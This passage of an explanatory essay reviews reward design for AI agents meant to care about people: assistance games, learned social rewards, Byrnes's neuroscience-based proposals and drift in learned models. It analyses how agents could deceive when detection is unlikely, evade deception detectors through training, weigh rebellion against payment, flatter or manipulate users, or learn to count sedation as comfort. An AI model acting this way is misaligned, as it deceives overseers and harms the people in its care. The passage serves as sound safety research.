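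PPO, one of the algorithms from the homeostasis gridworlds, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses one part of its network to predict the blueprint and another to predict what the person will do next. It chooses its actions separately, by searching through possible sequences of them as chess programs do.

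It also needs a model of the person. Models that assumed near-perfect play predicted people badly, and finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes when real people finished 25 percent. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. The table shows results with this simulated person, comparing AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper:

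| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

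This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but weaker evidence that they solve the problem of care. The researchers wrote the reward by hand and used the true blueprints in training, so the assistant had to infer only which house the person wanted. There is no such blueprint for a patient's welfare. Even here, a small change to the reward was risky. To help PPO learn, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could reward it for stopping the person from building.

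*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language. Its assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. In the off-switch example, a question that revealed the action's true worth would be worth asking at any penalty below 6. On household tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also learned that asking is often pointless when users can easily correct a mistake afterwards. By contrast, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort.

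*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because the person chooses actions that reveal the goal in a single step. The paper tests the method on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds. With its algorithms, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

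Their guarantee assumes that the assistant observes the true reward after each round and that the person also follows a suitable learning algorithm. The person's wishes may change from round to round, but not in response to the game, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits when wishes can respond to the game.

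### Six kinds of reward compared

| Reward | What someone must specify | Source of information about welfare | Typical way of gaming or failing | How people correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | Set points, shape of the drive, value of shutdown | The agent's internal sensors | Freezing a sensor, or creating needs if losses count too little | Change the set point or formula, which a planning agent may resist |
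| Coupled | The other being's set points, the coupling weight, the value of death or departure | Sensors or expressions | Hiding signs of need, or removing the sufferer | Adjust the weight, or add an independent sensor |
| Empowerment | Which states or goals count, the horizon, a model of the person | Predictions of what the person can do | Adding useless options, or blocking commitments | Reweight the goals or change the horizon |
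| Team | Whose payoffs count, and how to divide credit | Members' payoffs | Free riding, staged cooperation, harm to outsiders | Audit the payoffs, and include outsiders |
| Preference-trained | Who compares what, and how choices relate to reward | Ratings and comparisons | Flattery, deception, targeting vulnerable users | Collect new comparisons and retrain, or withdraw the model |
| Assistance game | A prior over goals and a model of the person | The person's actions, answers and corrections | Dismissing corrections because of a wrong prior or model | Correct the robot during use, if its prior allows for the error |

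Experiments have shown some of these differences. Coupling made simulated agents share food. Inequity aversion and influence rewards changed how much groups harvested. Training on user ratings produced targeted manipulation, though only with simulated users, while the flattering GPT-4o update affected real users. In Minecraft, an assistant trained with an assistance game was more helpful than one trained by imitation, both in simulation and with real people.

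Other differences rest on proofs about simplified models. The proofs cover the robot's reason to leave its off switch working, how a sign error in the robot undermines that reason, and how means get confused with ends. They are valid, but they don't show how often their assumptions hold in trained systems.

The claims most relevant to safety still rest mainly on argument rather than experiment. Nobody has shown that a capable agent with a bounded drive accepts new targets more readily than one without, or that assistance games prevent deception when the model of the person is wrong. None of the experiments described here trained agents with all six kinds of reward on the same task, so we can't compare how often each kind fails.

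It is also unclear whether written rewards are easier to check than learned ones. A designer can read a formula and calculate that it scores a crash higher than staying parked, while a reward model is a large network that nobody can read this way. But people can test both kinds by using them to score examples of good and bad behaviour, and seven of the nine driving formulas that Knox describes were published without passing that test.

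## Built-in rewards combined with learned models

A designer doesn't have to choose between a written reward and a learned one. In hybrid learning, a fixed rule computes the reward from the output of a model that the agent learns. Yoshida and Man's agents worked this way when they learned to estimate a partner's hunger from its expression. In general, the reward is

r = f(m(x))

where x is what the agent observes, m is the learned model and f is the fixed rule. Even a correct f gives the wrong reward if m is wrong.

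### Judging others by one's own reward

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with inequity aversion and other social preferences without showing them other agents' payoffs. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. A fixed social preference turns this estimate into a reward.

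In Cleanup and in a game where some agents must lower their own reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave a room, the best of these agents matched agents that received the true payoffs. With inequity aversion in Cleanup, they produced more than the agents with the true payoffs, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents with the true payoffs collected the most, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. The learned models were weakest in Harvest, partly because the large penalty for fining dominated their training.

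An agent's own behaviour can also make its model less accurate. An agent that only cleans the river rarely eats an apple, so its model may stop predicting correctly what apples are worth. Each model was therefore repeatedly retrained on steps that had brought a reward.

A model that accurately predicts average payoffs can still produce the wrong inequity penalty. Suppose an agent has 1 point and another gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, but the first agent can't observe which. The model predicts 1, so the penalty is zero, although the true payoffs always differ by 1. The estimate is wrong for a different reason when agents value different things, as with the robot that kept its patients at 15°C.

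### A caregiver who leaves

A learned model can also supply an agent's later values. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) placed an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. The agent lost 0.045 in reward for each move forward and received 0.4 from a caregiver when it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, because moving still lowered its reward and reaching the square no longer earned any.

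Another agent had an internal social reward model, a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ from the caregiver and Rᵢ from the internal model. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

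The internal reward also guided new learning. The researchers raised some agents with one obstacle and then gave them five. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's true rewards, though a small difference might not show up in ten runs. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the reward model only has to score one action at a time, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of actions right.

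Incomplete internalisation was harmful. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. In one example, it moved in loops. Each doubling of the data cut the model's error about tenfold, so if that pattern holds throughout, using a twelfth of the data would make the error almost 4,000 times larger.

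Even a small error can cause such loops. Suppose a trip to the square takes four moves forward and one turn. It earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, or 0.044 per step. If the internal model wrongly predicts 0.05 for turning on the spot, the agent earns more by turning.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested helping. A boulder blocked another player's path to a goal until the agent moved it, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached the goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal model kept helping in new grids, while the ordinary learner stopped. The researchers warn that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

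Real caregivers are less consistent than this simulated one. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) trains reward models on four kinds of caregiver feedback, including emotional responses, from recorded conversations with children. It then uses each reward model to train a child-like language model, and compares the results with those from an idealised reward that targets grammatical errors directly.

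### Byrnes's argument from human instincts

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner started with a learner that already valued social reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, asks what built-in reward would make an agent care about people at all. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he complains that textbooks spend a few paragraphs on choosing a reward and hundreds of pages on maximising it. He expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward not to care whether people live or die.

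His main reason for hope is that people are not all like this. A companion post from December 2025, *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), describes human social instincts as an apparent "existence proof" that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The human brain learns by reinforcement from an innate reward function.
2. People who learn this way are often compassionate, even when nobody could punish them for being selfish.
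3. The innate reward function is a main cause of their compassion.
4. Engineers could build a reward function that has a similar effect on a very capable AI system.

The existence proof needs only the first three premises, but it helps AI designers only if the fourth is also true.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. Byrnes told a commenter that the premise is controversial. It is false if the term covers only the algorithms in current AI papers, and much easier to defend in the broad sense that psychologists use. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem, which contains the innate drives.

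The second premise is true but narrow. Byrnes says only that the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following "at least, sometimes". Most people also live among others about as strong as themselves, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how an agent that nobody could restrain would behave.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on outward actions or the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature fits this definition. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm, because in practice a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are caught.

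Suppose a lie gives an agent 5 points but brings a penalty of 20 points if someone detects it. The agent then gains on average by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 25 percent. A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts could instead apply the penalty whenever the agent plans to deceive, even if nobody notices the lie. But this requires a mechanism for recognising deceptive plans, and if it recognises fewer than a quarter of them, the agent still gains on average by lying.

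Rewards that depend on internal states already exist. Byrnes gives the example of curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for novelty. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) trained agents in small grids to infer their own level of "pain" from what they observed, and included this estimate in the agents' reward. These agents generally learned significantly better than standard ones, but the experiment was about exploration, not care for others.

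For social rewards, Byrnes proposes a single brain circuit with different effects depending on who the other person is. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides its output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

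Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant even when the friend is far away and the person is only thinking about it. Byrnes explains this using fear of spiders as a simpler case. If the penalty for a nearby spider applied only when the spider was in view, people would learn to close their eyes. In his account, a learned predictor links the person's thoughts to the reward, so believing a spider is nearby also triggers a real penalty. He calls this generalisation upstream of the reward.

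Approval reward likewise applies to imagined admiration, which Byrnes thinks people experience as pride. It can lead someone to plan, or even deceive, in order to impress a friend tomorrow. But it also makes an honest act feel good at the time, and he thinks this immediate reward doesn't directly encourage scheming because it doesn't depend on a future result.

In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post about approval, a critic argued that approval can sustain the punishment of norm violations but can't explain how that punishment began. Byrnes called this good pushback and suggested that social patterns first arise from non-social causes and then become causes themselves. This explanation is possible, but it means approval alone would not give an AI system good norms.

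Sympathy can also fail to produce help. Suppose a friend's suffering gives a person a reward of −5. Helping would remove the −5 but take effort worth 3, so the person would gain 2. Looking away would also remove it and might take effort worth only 0.1, for a gain of 4.9. Byrnes lists this motive to look away, along with ways of seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really a person. He thinks approval is part of the reason people don't always look away, because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

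### Does decency come from the reward or from upbringing?

The third premise is harder to test, because every person has both innate drives and an upbringing. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special evolved mechanism, since a learned model of one's own rewards naturally responds to similar situations in others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If another person's pain never leads to a penalty for the observer, the observer should learn to tell it apart from their own.

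Byrnes offers a thought experiment against another possible explanation, that people are kind only because kindness usually benefits them. An all-powerful being offers him worse and worse deals, ending with one in which it destroys a planet of happy aliens and his spouse gets a bubble tea. No one would ever know, and he would never meet the aliens, but he would still refuse. Most readers probably would too, though what people say about such a choice is weak evidence of how their motives arose.

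Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment separates the effects of built-in mechanisms and upbringing, which can't be done with people. Both agents had the same upbringing, but only the one with a built-in mechanism for internalising rewards stayed helpful. The same mechanism would presumably have preserved cruelty if the caregiver had rewarded it. In that grid, the caregiver determined the agent's values and the built-in mechanism determined whether they lasted. If people are similar, Byrnes's existence proof applies to innate drives together with a human childhood, so copying the drives alone may not be enough.

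A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* said that people learn to drive quickly largely because they already have years of experience of the world, and because others designed the roads for them. Another commenter thinks that language models similarly gain a range of possible behaviours by learning from human text, and that the reward then selects among them.

### From brains to machines

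The fourth premise is the least certain, because nobody has written the reward function it requires. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design*, one commenter suggested searching for good rewards by simulating many agents together. Byrnes answered that a search is useless if every candidate is bad, so theory first has to find a family of rewards with some good members. He agreed that trial and error would then help to set the strength of each drive, but warned that an AI system that passed the tests might feel compassion for other AI systems and none for people.

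Another commenter recommended papers that define goals under which an agent accepts shutdown. Byrnes replied that such definitions often leave out the difficult step of finding which part of a learned world model represents a person or a shutdown switch. His own proposal has the same difficulty.

The same commenter later argued that the problem already has a satisfactory answer, citing work by William MacAskill. Developers would pay AI systems and train them to value wealth w by the formula

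u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 0.01 per dollar, a certain payment of $300 is worth 0.95. A rebellion with a 90 percent chance of success is worth at most 0.9, however much the system would gain, so it prefers the payment. The commenter says this works whatever else the system values and makes reward hacking impossible. The calculation is right for an agent that has this attitude to risk. But it gives the agent a reason to keep a bargain, not to care. The agent could also still earn its payments by fooling whoever judges its work.

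### Can an agent fool a reward that reads its thoughts?

Many researchers consider it dangerous to train a system on readings of its internal states. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises every thought that a detector recognises as deceptive, it favours both honest thoughts and deceptive thoughts that the detector misses.

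Byrnes agrees that this rules out the simple approach for today's language models. He thinks brains avoid the most direct form of the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while rewards update only the desires, which score each thought as good or bad. A penalty for deceptive thoughts therefore makes deception less attractive without directly changing how the beliefs represent it. Mohamed and colleagues used a similar safeguard. They never used the social reward to train the model that estimated other agents' outcomes.

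In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction to the post. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans. With the earlier numbers, the plan that sets off the detector earns −15 and the one that doesn't earns +5. The reward can't directly create the undetected plan, but if the agent tries it by chance, training will reinforce it. An agent that tries it once in 10,000 attempts will try it about 100 times in a million, so its rarity is little protection during long training.

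One commenter suggested that the human system is robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful in many ways. Similarly, a commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that a learner wouldn't unlearn a concept that triggers painful sympathy if it also needed the concept to earn rewards. Byrnes replied to the first commenter that the model can stay accurate while its connection to the reward weakens. A person can know that someone is suffering and feel nothing. This seems right, and it means that we can't tell whether an agent cares about people by testing what it knows about them.

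Other commenters discussed how to build the separation into AI systems. One proposed letting such rewards change only the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that a language model may not have any. Another doubted that brains have a system like this for something as complicated as caring about others' mental states. Companies are still interested in the general approach. Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues that developers now train a model, test it and adjust the setup by guesswork, and that they should learn to steer training while it is under way.

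### When the learned concept of a person drifts

A hybrid reward can also go wrong after training if the learned model changes. Suppose a robot multiplies each patient's need by a "person" score from its network, and the score for a patient in the next room is 0.9. If the network keeps learning and treats every moment without a visible face as an example of "no person", the score may fall by 10% each time. After 20 such moments it is 0.11, and the robot gives little weight to the needs of anyone out of sight.

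Byrnes thinks the brain prevents this by pausing the learning. The learned concept of a person updates only when innate detectors for faces, voices and touch indicate that a person is really present. At other times, it still responds to thoughts about people. With this pause, the robot's score would stay at 0.9.

If learning stays paused, the concept can't correct its early mistakes or adapt to new cases. If patients in oxygen masks score only 0.3, a robot that rarely recognises a masked face gets few chances to improve. Byrnes says that stopping all such learning after a fixed time is too crude, and that he has no elegant solution.

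Balogh tested another safeguard in a small world where a learner prepares a response before saying it to someone. He trained the network further to make its representations of a harmless and a harmful response more alike. The system accepted each change only if a new readout, a simple layer for judging acceptability, could still separate the required cases by a set margin. Learners with this protection completed all 270 speech episodes without saying a harmful word.

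The method works because the world is finite and Balogh could list the required judgements. Such a list can easily miss something, as another of his results shows. When he trained the "mother" network mainly on what the learner currently did, its visible error was about one in a million, but its error over all possible situations and actions was 13 to 27 percent. A learner whose behaviour later changed would have moved into the cases that the mother judged badly. Training the mother on actions the learner had not chosen removed the discrepancy.

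### The ward robot and sedation

Suppose the hospital gives its ward robot a fixed reward equal to the patient's comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier estimates comfort from the patient's face, movements and speech. At first it scores patients at 0.75 after treatment for the cause of their pain and at 0.6 under sedation, so the robot arranges treatment.

The hospital retrains the classifier every week on patients' charts, counting anyone who made no complaint as comfortable. Three-quarters of treated patients don't complain, so their score stays at 0.75. Sedated patients never complain. If each week's training moves their score a tenth of the way towards 1, the scores change as follows:

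| Week | Treating the cause | Sedation | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Treatment |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | Treatment |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Treatment |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | Treatment |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Treatment |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | Sedation |

The robot correctly follows the unchanged reward rule, but its learned model counts sedation as comfort. From week 5, its own choices also fill the charts with sedated patients who don't complain, which reinforces the error. Doubling the weight on comfort wouldn't help, because it would double both scores. A detector for deceptive thoughts would find nothing either, because the robot isn't hiding anything.

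Byrnes's pause would prevent this drift if the classifier learned only from patients who were awake and able to answer. Charts of sedated patients would then have no effect, and their score would stay at 0.6. A test like Balogh's would also catch the drift, but only if someone thought to include sedation in it. If every update had to keep treatment at least 0.1 above sedation, the hospital would accept the change in week 1, when the gap is 0.11, and reject the one in week 2, when it is 0.07.

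A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that agents could treat a reward as evidence of what is valuable, not as the value itself. A robot designed this way would have no reason to tamper with the comfort score, since tampering would only make its evidence worse. It would still choose sedation if it believed the score was accurate for sedated patients.

Even an accurate classifier could reward sedation, because sedation sometimes does make people feel better. Byrnes points out that sympathy alone gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes, and that the desire for approval usually stops them. The robot could have a similar penalty for actions that nurses would disapprove of, but it would need a learned model of their approval, which can drift too. If overworked nurses come to prefer quiet patients, that penalty will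 shrink just as the score for sedation rises. A complete ban on sedation would also be wrong, because a dying patient in severe pain may ask for it.
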